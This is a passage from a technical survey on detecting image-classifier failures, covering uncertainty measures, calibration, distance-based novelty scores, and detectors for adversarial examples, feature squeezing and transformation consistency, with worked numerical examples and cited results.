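Predictive entropy mixes the two. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain how to separate them using several passes. Take the entropy of the average prediction, then subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions:

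I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

This is the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, or roughly how much the passes disagree. The table shows two images with the same average prediction.

| Image | Probability of "dog" in four passes | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

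When an input is ambiguous, every pass assigns similar probabilities to the plausible classes, but when it is unfamiliar, each pass assigns a high probability to one class, and that class varies between passes because the training data didn't determine the answer. Some papers instead use the variance of the probabilities across passes, which Smith and Gal show is approximately the same measure.

A novel-class image, such as a fox, should raise the uncertainty due to missing data, since the classifier has learned nothing about foxes. A corruption can raise either this uncertainty or the uncertainty due to ambiguity. Light frost on a lens may leave a dog recognisable but make the picture unlike any in the training set, which is a case of missing data. Heavy blur may erase the difference between a dog and a cat, which creates ambiguity. Adding blurred images to the training set makes the classifier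 familiar with blur but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Mutual information alone is therefore a doubtful choice for detecting corruptions, and total entropy is safer.

In theory, mutual information should be better for novel classes, but its practical results are weaker, and it had no advantage on novel classes in FD-Shifts. One likely reason is that dropout samples too narrow a range of networks. Smith and Gal found regions far from the training images where a dropout network's passes still agreed, and they proposed using ensembles to cover these regions. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison by Valdenegro-Toro and Mori in which ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty better than dropout did.

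### Good calibration does not separate right from wrong

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when its MSP is 80%. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the images into bins by MSP, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the images:

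ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good failure detection, because detection depends on the order of the scores, which ECE does not measure. Suppose two classifiers each label 80 of 100 images correctly. The first gives every image an MSP of 0.8. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC for detecting errors is only 0.5 because errors and correct answers have the same score. The second gives its correct answers an MSP of 0.6 and its errors 0.4. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.4, but its AUROC is 1 because a threshold of 0.5 separates all the errors from the correct answers.

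Many calibration methods adjust the scores after training. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that an adjustment can't improve a detector if it keeps the images in the same order. Some adjustments can make a detector worse. For example, histogram binning replaces all the scores in a bin with one value, so the detector can no longer rank the images within that bin.

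The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. Engineers choose T on held-out images, and a T above 1 makes the classifier less confident. Images keep the same order by margin, since every margin is divided by T, but their order by MSP can change when there are more than two classes. With T at 2, the MSP of image B in the first table falls from 0.79 to 0.58 and that of image C from 0.73 to 0.62, so C now ranks above B. Rabanser and Papernot found that such changes in order have little effect overall. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently improved the ECE of three networks but left their excess AURC nearly the same. Ensembles of five networks reduced excess AURC the most.

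Calibration during training can make a detector worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with several popular calibration methods and used the MSP to detect their errors. For one CIFAR-10 network, mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%, lowered the AUROC to 0.819. Focal loss reduced the ECE to 1.6% and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.907. On ImageNet, all three methods lowered the AUROC, by at most about 0.01.

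Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods reduce overconfidence by lowering confidence on all predictions, which makes the confidence scores of correct and incorrect predictions overlap more. Temperature scaling didn't help either, even when they gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the best temperature on the test images.

The harm isn't universal. In their tables, mixup gave a better AURC than ordinary training for three of the four networks on CIFAR-100, because it also made the classifiers more accurate. Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues combined two training methods designed to find "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. On the same CIFAR-10 network, this cut the ECE to 0.5% and raised the AUROC to 0.938.

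Rabanser and Papernot suggest checking whether there is room for improvement by training a small additional model to predict the classifier's errors, for example from its features. If this model can't beat the classifier's own confidence, the ranking is probably close to the best available. Calibration remains useful when people read the score as a probability, such as when a doctor decides whether a diagnosis with 80% confidence is good enough.

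### Confidence as corruption grows

Ideally, a classifier's confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy when images get worse. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption grew, whichever method they used. The table gives the ECE over all 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

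| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruptions but did worse than other methods on severe ones, because the best temperature for clean images is too low for severely corrupted ones. Ensembles were the most robust to corruption. Their size alone does not explain this, since a single network with twice as many filters per layer was no better calibrated than the original under medium or heavy corruption.

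This tested calibration, which is a poor guide to detection for the reasons above. Zhu and colleagues measured detection directly, averaging results over 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at five strengths. For the network with an AUROC of 0.908 on clean images, the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors on corrupted images was 0.795, and their flat-solution method reached 0.847. The MSP therefore still works on corrupted images, but it is worse at detecting errors there, and the classifier makes more of them.

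More recent tests confirm part of the 2019 findings. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeats the procedure with a newer CIFAR-10 network. At the highest corruption strength, the accuracy of Monte Carlo dropout fell from 93.6% to 57.8% and its ECE rose from 0.021 to 0.251. Deep ensembles were the best method on clean, corrupted and novel images. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new scanner or a different country. Ensembles of just three networks were better calibrated than single networks. Adding some unrelated pictures of textures when fitting the temperature improved the calibration of single networks under shift, but often worsened it on ordinary images.

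Some newer networks do not follow this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet. The three older networks became more overconfident as the corruption grew, as in the 2019 results. The three newer ones, trained on a much larger set of images, were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as the corruption grew. On clean images, ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer.

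The ECE falls partly by coincidence, because corruption lowers accuracy faster than confidence, and in an underconfident network this brings the two closer together. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence, so corruption no longer has this effect. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images to 0.016, but it raised the ECE of EVA, another new network, by 0.034 at the highest corruption strength. When Hekler and colleagues retrained two of the newer networks on photographs of skin lesions, the ECE rose with the error rate, as it did in older networks. They suspect that the unusual results on ImageNet come from pretraining on many similar pictures. Someone working with medical or industrial images should probably expect the ECE to rise with the error rate.

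None of these results shows that newer networks are better at ranking their errors. Rabanser and Papernot did test ranking, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue images from a new hospital. The stronger the corruption, the further the classifier's ordering of its answers was from perfect.

### Why attacks raise confidence

Fog usually makes a classifier less confident because it doesn't push the image toward any particular class. An attacker, however, computes changes that either reduce the probability of the correct class or increase the probability of a chosen wrong one. Since the probabilities add up to 1, any probability the correct class loses goes to the other classes, usually to just one of them. Smith and Gal point out that low entropy is therefore a side effect of trying to change the label.

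An attack could change the logits of the clean dog image, introduced at the start of this section, from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 8, 0).

| Photograph | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Label | MSP | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 2, 1, 0 | dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Attacked dog | 1, 8, 0 | cat | 0.999 | 7 | 0.01 |

All three scores now rank the attacked image as safer than the clean one. If an attack does this to most images, the AUROC falls below 0.5, as later measurements with the PGD attack show. Calibration can't fix this. Temperature scaling with T = 2 reduces the MSPs to 0.51 and 0.95 but leaves them in the same order.

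The MSP can detect an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, but the attacker has no reason to stop there. Further steps in the same direction keep raising the wrong class's logit until the change to the image reaches the allowed limit.

Averaging over several networks helps only if the attack fails on some of them. Suppose an ensemble has five networks that all give the clean dog image logits of (2, 1, 0), and the attack fools one of them as in the table but does not affect the other four. The average probabilities become 53% dog, 40% cat and 7% horse. The label is still correct, but the MSP has fallen from 0.67 to 0.53, which helps the detector flag the image. If the attacker has access to all five networks and fools every one in the same way, the average MSP is 0.999 again.

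Mutual information has the same weakness. Smith and Gal suggest that attacked images may lie away from natural ones, in regions where the passes disagree, and they found mutual information useful for detecting attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. But entropy is never negative, so by the formula for I, mutual information can't exceed H(p̄). For example, if the averaged prediction for an attacked photograph of a dog has an entropy of 0.01, the mutual information is at most 0.01. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough therefore defeats both scores.

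### When to start with confidence

Confidence is the right first choice for detecting a classifier's errors when nobody is trying to fool the classifier. FD-Shifts supports this for ordinary and corrupted images. *Failure detection in medical image classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) also supports it for images of the same kind as the training data. It compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the more advanced scores consistently beat a simple softmax baseline.

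The MSP in 64-bit precision or the margin is a sensible starting point, since either takes almost no extra computation. If the system can run five forward passes, an ensemble usually improves both the labels and the ranking of errors. Dropout is less reliable. In the ImageNet tests by Ovadia and colleagues, it improved the ECE, but its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities, was slightly worse than the single classifier's.

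Confidence can fail badly at detecting novel classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average MSP of 92% on printed letters, higher than its 86% average on the digits it misclassified.

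## Scores based on distance from the training data

Softmax compares the classes only with one another, so a classifier can be confident about an image that resembles none of them. Distance scores instead measure how far an image's features, the values from which the last layer computes the logits, are from those of the training images. A CIFAR-100 classifier may have 512 features but only 100 logits, so the features can hold information that the logits lose.

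### The Mahalanobis score

The best-known distance score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It takes four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and average the features φ(x) within each class c. This gives one mean, μ_c, per class.
2. Subtract from each training image's features the mean of its own class, and compute the covariance matrix Σ of the remainders. It records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. All classes share one Σ.
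3. For a new image, compute the squared distance to every class mean: d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
4. Keep the smallest of these distances, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01. The mean is (0, 0) for dogs and (5, 0) for cats. One new image has features (2, 0) and another has (0, 0.5).

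| Features | Squared distance to dogs | Squared distance to cats | Score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4/1 = 4 | 9/1 = 9 | 4 | 92.4% |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.25/0.01 = 25 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 25 | 99.9996% |

The second image is closer to the dogs in straight-line distance (0.5 against 2), but the second feature normally varies by only about 0.1. A value of 0.5 is therefore five standard deviations from the mean, and the Mahalanobis score rates the second image as much more unusual than the first. The classifier's confidence gives the opposite ranking.

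The probabilities in the last column rest on the assumptions that each class forms a Gaussian cloud around its mean, that the clouds share the covariance Σ, and that dogs and cats are equally common. Under the first two assumptions, the class probabilities have the same form as the output of a softmax layer, which is how Lee and colleagues justify the score. The term φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is the same for both classes, so it cancels out of the softmax but remains in the distance. However, the features of a network that ends in a softmax layer don't have to form Gaussian clouds, and in many networks they don't.

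### Nearest neighbours, energy, clipping and residuals

The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) avoids the Gaussian assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th closest training image. This requires more storage and time. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and a network with 2,048 features, the stored vectors take up about 10 gigabytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the Mahalanobis means and covariance. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a detector built on stored training features is open to privacy attacks.

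The energy score isn't a distance at all, but it too recovers something that the softmax discards, namely the overall size of the logits:

E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give identical probabilities, with a maximum softmax probability of 0.67, but their energy scores are 2.4 and 12.4. Unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller logits, so the detector flags an image when its energy score is low. Some papers define energy with a minus sign.

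Images of novel classes often produce a few abnormally large features, which can make the classifier overconfident. ReAct caps every feature at a limit b, chosen from the training images, before the network computes the logits. It then computes the energy score as usual. Suppose the dog logit is the sum of three features. A dog with features (1.5, 1.8, 1.6) has a logit of 4.9, and a fox with features (0.5, 0.8, 9) has a logit of 10.3. With b at 2, the dog's logit stays at 4.9 and the fox's drops to 3.3.

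ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines a distance with the energy score. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the residual, the part of a new image's features that lies outside them. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the score as

ViM(x) = E(x) − α · ‖residual‖

where α puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. In the two-feature example, the training images vary mainly along the first feature, so the residual is 0 for the image at (2, 0) and 0.5 for the one at (0, 0.5).

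### One framework for novel classes and attacks

Lee and colleagues wanted a single method for novel-class images and adversarial perturbations, since both should have features unlike those of the training images. They added two refinements to the basic score. One nudges every pixel of the test image by a small amount in the direction that reduces its distance, which is Goodfellow and colleagues' attack recipe turned to the opposite purpose. In their experiments this pulled ordinary images and novel ones further apart. The other refinement computes the score at several layers of the network and adds up the results:

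M(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

M_ℓ is the score at layer ℓ, with its sign reversed so that familiar images score high, and α_ℓ is that layer's weight. The table shows the effect on a CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the novel images.

| Score | AUROC | House numbers caught when 95% of CIFAR-10 images are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.939 | 54.5% |
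| With pixel adjustment | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| With both | 0.991 | 96.4% |

The full method also detected four kinds of attack on the same network, with AUROCs between 0.916 and 0.999, when its weights were fitted to each attack separately. However, Capelli and colleagues found that the method added 25 times the classifier's own running time on a convolutional network and 47 times on a vision transformer.

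### Fitting the weights on one kind of input and testing on another

Lee and colleagues fitted the weights α_ℓ by logistic regression on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 abnormal ones from the same dataset as the test images. The 0.991 in the table is therefore the result for a detector fitted using images of house numbers, and people who deploy a detector rarely have examples of the abnormal images it will encounter.

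Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the test with weights fitted on attacked images instead. The table gives the AUROCs for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Novel images | MSP | Weights fitted on the same dataset | Weights fitted on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.795 | 0.984 | 0.844 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.772 | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.758 | 0.982 | 0.823 |

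The method still beat the MSP, but it lost about half of its advantage on Tiny ImageNet and more than 70% of it on the other two datasets. The size of this drop varies a good deal between networks. With a DenseNet, also trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on scenes fell only from 0.980 to 0.979.

Capelli and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test in 2025. They fitted the weights for two CIFAR-100 networks on either house numbers or photographs of places (Places365) and tested each fit on both datasets.

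| Version | Convolutional, places | Convolutional, house numbers | Transformer, places | Transformer, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, no fitting | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Fitted on the tested dataset | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fitted on the other dataset | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

An AUROC of 0.03 is far worse than guessing. It means that in 97% of pairs, the detector scored an ordinary CIFAR-100 image as more abnormal than a photograph of a place. This may be because logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight. If house numbers, which contain little detail, lie unusually close to the class means at some layer, the fit will treat closeness as evidence of abnormality, and the detector will then score more detailed photographs as normal. Using the last layer alone would have worked better for the transformer, and it needs no abnormal examples.

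Capelli and colleagues tested only the version fitted on corrupted images when they evaluated detection of corruptions. They treat its results as an upper limit for detectors that have no corrupted images to learn from.

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tuned detectors on images whose classes don't appear in the test sets. The multi-layer score then did badly even on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.604 for near novel classes and 0.739 for far ones. The last layer alone reached 0.842 and 0.897. Before interpreting any result for the multi-layer method, I would check which abnormal images were used to set the weights.

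### Results depend on the network

Even the last-layer score works only when the features roughly match its assumptions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a hand-checked set of novel-class photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the Mahalanobis score also accepted 31.3% of the novel images on one network and 58.2% on the other, although the second network was the more accurate classifier.

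They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. In the second network, length varied far more than it would if the classes formed Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not the class was novel. Plain images, such as a solid black rectangle, produce short vectors, so they often passed as familiar.

To fix this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This cut the second network's 58.2% to 31.3%. Over 44 networks and five novel-class datasets, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The averages for other methods were 41.9% for ViM, 48.9% for nearest neighbours, 51.0% for ReAct, 52.7% for the MSP and 53.0% for energy.

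The choice of network can also reverse the ranking of the scores. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the five novel-class datasets that OpenOOD uses for ImageNet. The ResNet-50 column combines the near and far results of Zhang and colleagues, and the transformer column comes from Guglielmo and Masana.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Energy | 0.84 | 0.72 |
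| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| ViM | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Mahalanobis moves from last place to joint first, and ReAct drops from first to second-last. The training recipe also affects the results. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the ResNet-50 in the table, and ReAct failed to flag 99.4% of novel-class images on their model.

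Guglielmo and Masana proposed a method that needs no tuning. It ranks an image's features by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank in the training images, keeping only their order, and then computes the energy score. On ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network, this raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.85. On the vision transformer it reached 0.81, well below the plain Mahalanobis score.

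### When the detector must accept corrupted images

In all of these tests, the images to accept were unaltered photographs. A score could therefore do well by responding to unusual appearance rather than to new objects. Far novel-class datasets make this easier because, as *COOkeD* points out, their images also look different from the training set. Full-spectrum tests remove this shortcut by also requiring the detector to accept images of known classes whose appearance has changed.

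Yang, Zhou and Liu showed how large the effect can be, using a classifier of handwritten digits. The novel images were letters and pictures of clothing. In the standard test, the AUROC was 0.961 for the MSP and above 0.95 for both the energy and Mahalanobis scores. They then added digits from house numbers and scanned post, and the AUROC fell to 0.361 for the MSP, 0.316 for energy and 0.698 for Mahalanobis.

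They also built a score from only the mean and spread of each channel in the network's first layer, which capture style but hardly any shape. It reached 0.998 in the standard test, better than every detector meant to recognise new classes. Subtracting this style score from one based on the last layer's features gave 0.885 in the full-spectrum test, but the combined score reached only 0.939 in the standard test, below the MSP.

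The drop on ImageNet is smaller but still serious. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and resampled photographs, the MSP's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near novel classes and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones. For most of the other detectors, AUROC on the near classes fell by more than 0.10.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky separated the two kinds of change most cleanly, because the novel-class photographs in ImageNet-OOD come from the same source as ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the last two columns, corrupted images from ImageNet-C replace the ordinary ones.

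| Score | Novel classes against ordinary images | Novel classes against corrupted images | Failures among corrupted and novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.808 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.755 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.707 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.571 |
| ReAct | 0.634 | 0.414 | 0.602 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.519 |

The four scores that use features directly all fall below 0.5 in the middle column, so a corrupted picture of a known object usually received a more anomalous score than a clear picture of an unknown one. These scores were also worse than the MSP at detecting the classifier's errors. Even ViM's usual advantage over the MSP seems to come partly from differences in appearance. On OpenImage-O, a novel-class dataset from a different source, ViM scored 0.889 and the MSP 0.846, but on ImageNet-OOD the two tied.

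One photograph of an ostrich illustrates the problem. The MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct scores all originally ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the novel-class images. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still labelled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, and the MSP still ranked it above 95% of the novel-class images. Energy ranked it above only 84%, and ViM and ReAct above about 61%.

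Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky computed the scores with five ResNet-50 networks that had random weights. Without training, no image should score as more familiar than another, and on ImageNet-OOD the AUROCs were close to 0.5. But blurred images consistently scored as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

More varied training helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues' best full-spectrum result on near novel classes was 0.697. They obtained it with SHE, a score that compares features with a stored pattern for each class, on a network trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each training image. Without AugMix, SHE reached 0.612. They also found that DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of unlabelled images, did better than an ImageNet-trained network of the same design in both standard and full-spectrum tests.

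Some papers treat corrupted images as inputs that a detector should flag. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests how well detectors flag ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, on the grounds that a network's output may be unreliable for such images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also treats images from both datasets as ones to detect.

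Sensitivity to appearance is also useful in a detector meant to warn of dirty lenses. Even then, the random networks give reason for caution, because a score may rise with blur but fall with noise, and averaging over many corruptions can hide the difference.

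## Scores designed to catch adversarial examples

Confidence and distance scores both depend on how the network represents an image, and an attacker has a lot of control over that representation. Researchers therefore design attack detectors around side effects of the perturbation that are harder to hide. The wrong label may disappear when the image changes slightly. The perturbation may grow abruptly at one layer of the network instead of steadily. It may also change how closely the image matches words unrelated to the attacker's target label. If many attacked images arrive together, the spread of their features may differ from that of clean images.

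The attackers in the results below don't know about the detector. Attackers who do are a much harder test, which the section on attacked images covers.

### Squeezing an image and comparing the predictions

An adversarial perturbation relies on precise pixel values. Removing some of that precision usually leaves a clean photograph recognisable, but it can break the attack. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned this into a detector with four steps:

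1. Classify the image and keep its softmax probabilities p(x).
2. Make one or more simplified ("squeezed") copies and classify those too.
3. For each copy x′, add up the differences between the two sets of probabilities: score = Σ_k |p_k(x) − p_k(x′)|. This ranges from 0 to 2.
4. Take the largest score over all the copies, and flag the image if it exceeds a threshold.

Feature squeezing simplifies images in three ways. Reducing the colour depth rounds brightness values to fewer levels, for example 32 instead of 256. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Non-local smoothing replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from elsewhere in the image. Rounding tends to undo tiny changes spread over the whole image, while median smoothing removes isolated pixels that an attacker has changed a lot. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect,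 so the detector keeps the largest score.

The table shows the calculation for the clean and attacked dogs from the section on confidence. The probabilities for the squeezed copies are invented.

| Photograph | Original (dog, cat, horse) | Squeezed copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.60, 0.29, 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Attacked dog | 0.001, 0.999, 0.000 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 1.30 |

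The attacked dog's very high confidence fooled the MSP, but here it raises the score, because the original and squeezed predictions are further apart.

Feature squeezing needs no training and no attacked images. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of clean images. At that threshold, the best combinations of squeezers detected 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet.

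These averages hide large differences between attacks. The one-step attack in the table is Goodfellow and colleagues' method, and the multi-step attack repeats it in smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary between classes. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for a very small change that produces a wrong answer with a chosen level of confidence.

| Attack | Caught on CIFAR-10 | Caught on ImageNet |
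|---|---|---|
| One-step | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Multi-step | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner, six versions | 98–100% | 92–100% |

Six of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 were versions of Carlini and Wagner's, which raises the average. The multi-step attack is nearly the same as projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack, except that PGD adds a random starting point. The 85% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for PGD. Each figure also comes from only about 50 images.

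The differences reflect how easily smoothing undoes each attack. If the wrong label survives smoothing, the classifier's output changes little, so the attack is harder to detect. After median smoothing with a 2 × 2 window, the CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 83–88% of the Carlini and Wagner images, but only 56% of those from multi-step attacks and 38% of those from one-step attacks.

Squeezing harder doesn't solve this, because it also changes the predictions for clean images. With only two brightness levels per colour, the threshold on CIFAR-10 had to rise to 1.9997 out of a maximum of 2, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks. Even the 2 × 2 median filter, the best single squeezer on CIFAR-10, needed a threshold of 1.13.

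The clean images in these tests were ordinary test images without added fog, noise or blur, so the 5% false-alarm rate does not cover corrupted images. Smoothing removes natural noise as well as adversarial noise, so a grainy photograph might well trigger the detector.

### Mirroring, zooming and brightening

Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, used the same principle to detect both attacks and ordinary mistakes. Instead of removing detail, they applied changes that could occur in normal photography, such as mirroring the picture, zooming in by 5% or adjusting its brightness curve. They then compared the predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where t(x) is the transformed image:

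D = Σ_k p_k(x) · log( p_k(x) / p_k(t(x)) )

D is zero when the predictions match and large when the classifier gives a class a high probability on the original image but a low one on the transformed copy. If the squeezed copies in the table above were mirror images instead, D would be 0.01 for the clean dog image and 1.04 for the attacked one.

Many classifiers learn from mirrored photographs, but this training only rewards the right label for each version separately. It doesn't require the two outputs to match, so comparing them can still reveal errors. Bahat and colleagues found that the method detected errors about equally well in CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with and without mirrored images.

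This score needs no training either. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 0.976 with mirroring, 0.974 with zooming and 0.954 with the brightness change. When the attack was adjusted to produce more confident mistakes, the AUROCs of the MSP and a dropout-based detector fell to about 0.5 or below, but the mirroring score still worked well. PGD was also tested, but the paper gives no figures for it because it proved much easier to detect.

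The results for ordinary mistakes were less impressive. The table gives AUROCs for detecting misclassified images. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Score | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.842 |
| Mirroring | 0.814 | 0.835 | 0.852 |
| Small trained network | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The small network in the last row takes the logits of the original image and several transformed copies and predicts whether the classifier's label is wrong. It needs labelled images, ideally ones the classifier didn't train on. Bahat and colleagues recommend it only for ordinary mistakes, because an attacker could learn to fool the second network too. They didn't test either version on a set of corrupted images.

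Mirroring alone beat the MSP by at most 0.01 and did slightly worse than the MSP on classifiers fine-tuned with attacked images. A short proof helps explain why the gain is so small.

### When a transformation can change the label

Kalita and Singh (2026) proved in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a transformation can flip a label only if the logit margin is at most √2 times the size of the change in the logits.

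Let z_k be the logit of class k for the original image, and let Δ_k be the amount by which the transformation changes it. Let y be the original label and m the logit margin. If the label flips to class j, the new logit of j must be at least as large as that of y:

z_j + Δ_j ≥ z_y + Δ_y

Moving the terms around gives

z_y − z_j ≤ Δ_j − Δ_y

The left side is at least m, because j is either the runner-up or a class with a still lower logit. The right side is at most |Δ_j| + |Δ_y|. Therefore

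m ≤ |Δ_j| + |Δ_y|

For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two is (a − b)², which can't be negative. Taking square roots gives

|Δ_j| + |Δ_y| ≤ √2 · √(Δ_j² + Δ_y²)

Adding the squared changes of the other classes can only make the right side larger. If ‖Δ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, the result is

m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

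Suppose the logits are (4, 3, 1) and a transformation changes them by (−0.6, 0.6, 0). The new logits are (3.4, 3.6, 1), so the label flips. The size of the change is √0.72, or about 0.85, and multiplying it by √2 gives 1.2, which is more than the original margin of 1. No constant smaller than √2 would work in general, because a change of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) produces an exact tie and makes both sides of the inequality equal to 1.

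The inequality is necessary for the label to flip, but not sufficient. A change of (0.6, −0.6, 0) has the same size as the one in the example, but it widens the margin instead of flipping the label.

Whether a label flips depends on the margin and on how the transformation moves the logits. The detector can already compute the margin from the original image, so testing the label's consistency can add information only if the transformation moves the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images differently when their original logits are the same. Kalita and Singh prove that if the movement is unrelated to correctness among images with the same logits, no score that uses both the logits and the consistency results can achieve a higher AUROC than the best score that uses the logits alone.

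There is no obvious reason why a slight blur should change an ordinary photograph's logits more when the predicted label is wrong. The predicted label flips more often for images with small margins, but a detector can find those images without transforming them. This is consistent with the small gains from mirroring.

An attack makes the margin misleading. The attacked dog has logits of (1, 8, 0) and a margin of 7. If smoothing removes the perturbation and restores the clean logits of (2, 1, 0), the change is (1, −7, 0). Its size is 7.07, and multiplying by √2 gives 10, which is larger than the margin. A photograph of a cat could have the same logits of (1, 8, 0), but smoothing would probably change them much less. A consistency score could therefore separate the two images even though their confidence scores would be identical. Natural noise can also make a classifier overconfident, so consistency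 may help there too. Kalita and Singh tested both cases, and their results are in the section on running one detector on every kind of input.

The inequality can also be used without transforming the image being tested. The user first applies the transformations to a set of unlabelled images, records the largest value of √2‖Δ‖ for each image, and chooses a limit that about 95% of these values don't exceed. A new image of the same kind passes the check if its margin is above the limit. The chance that a new image passes and its label still flips under those transformations is at most 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the label is correct, and an attacked image with a large margin could pass.

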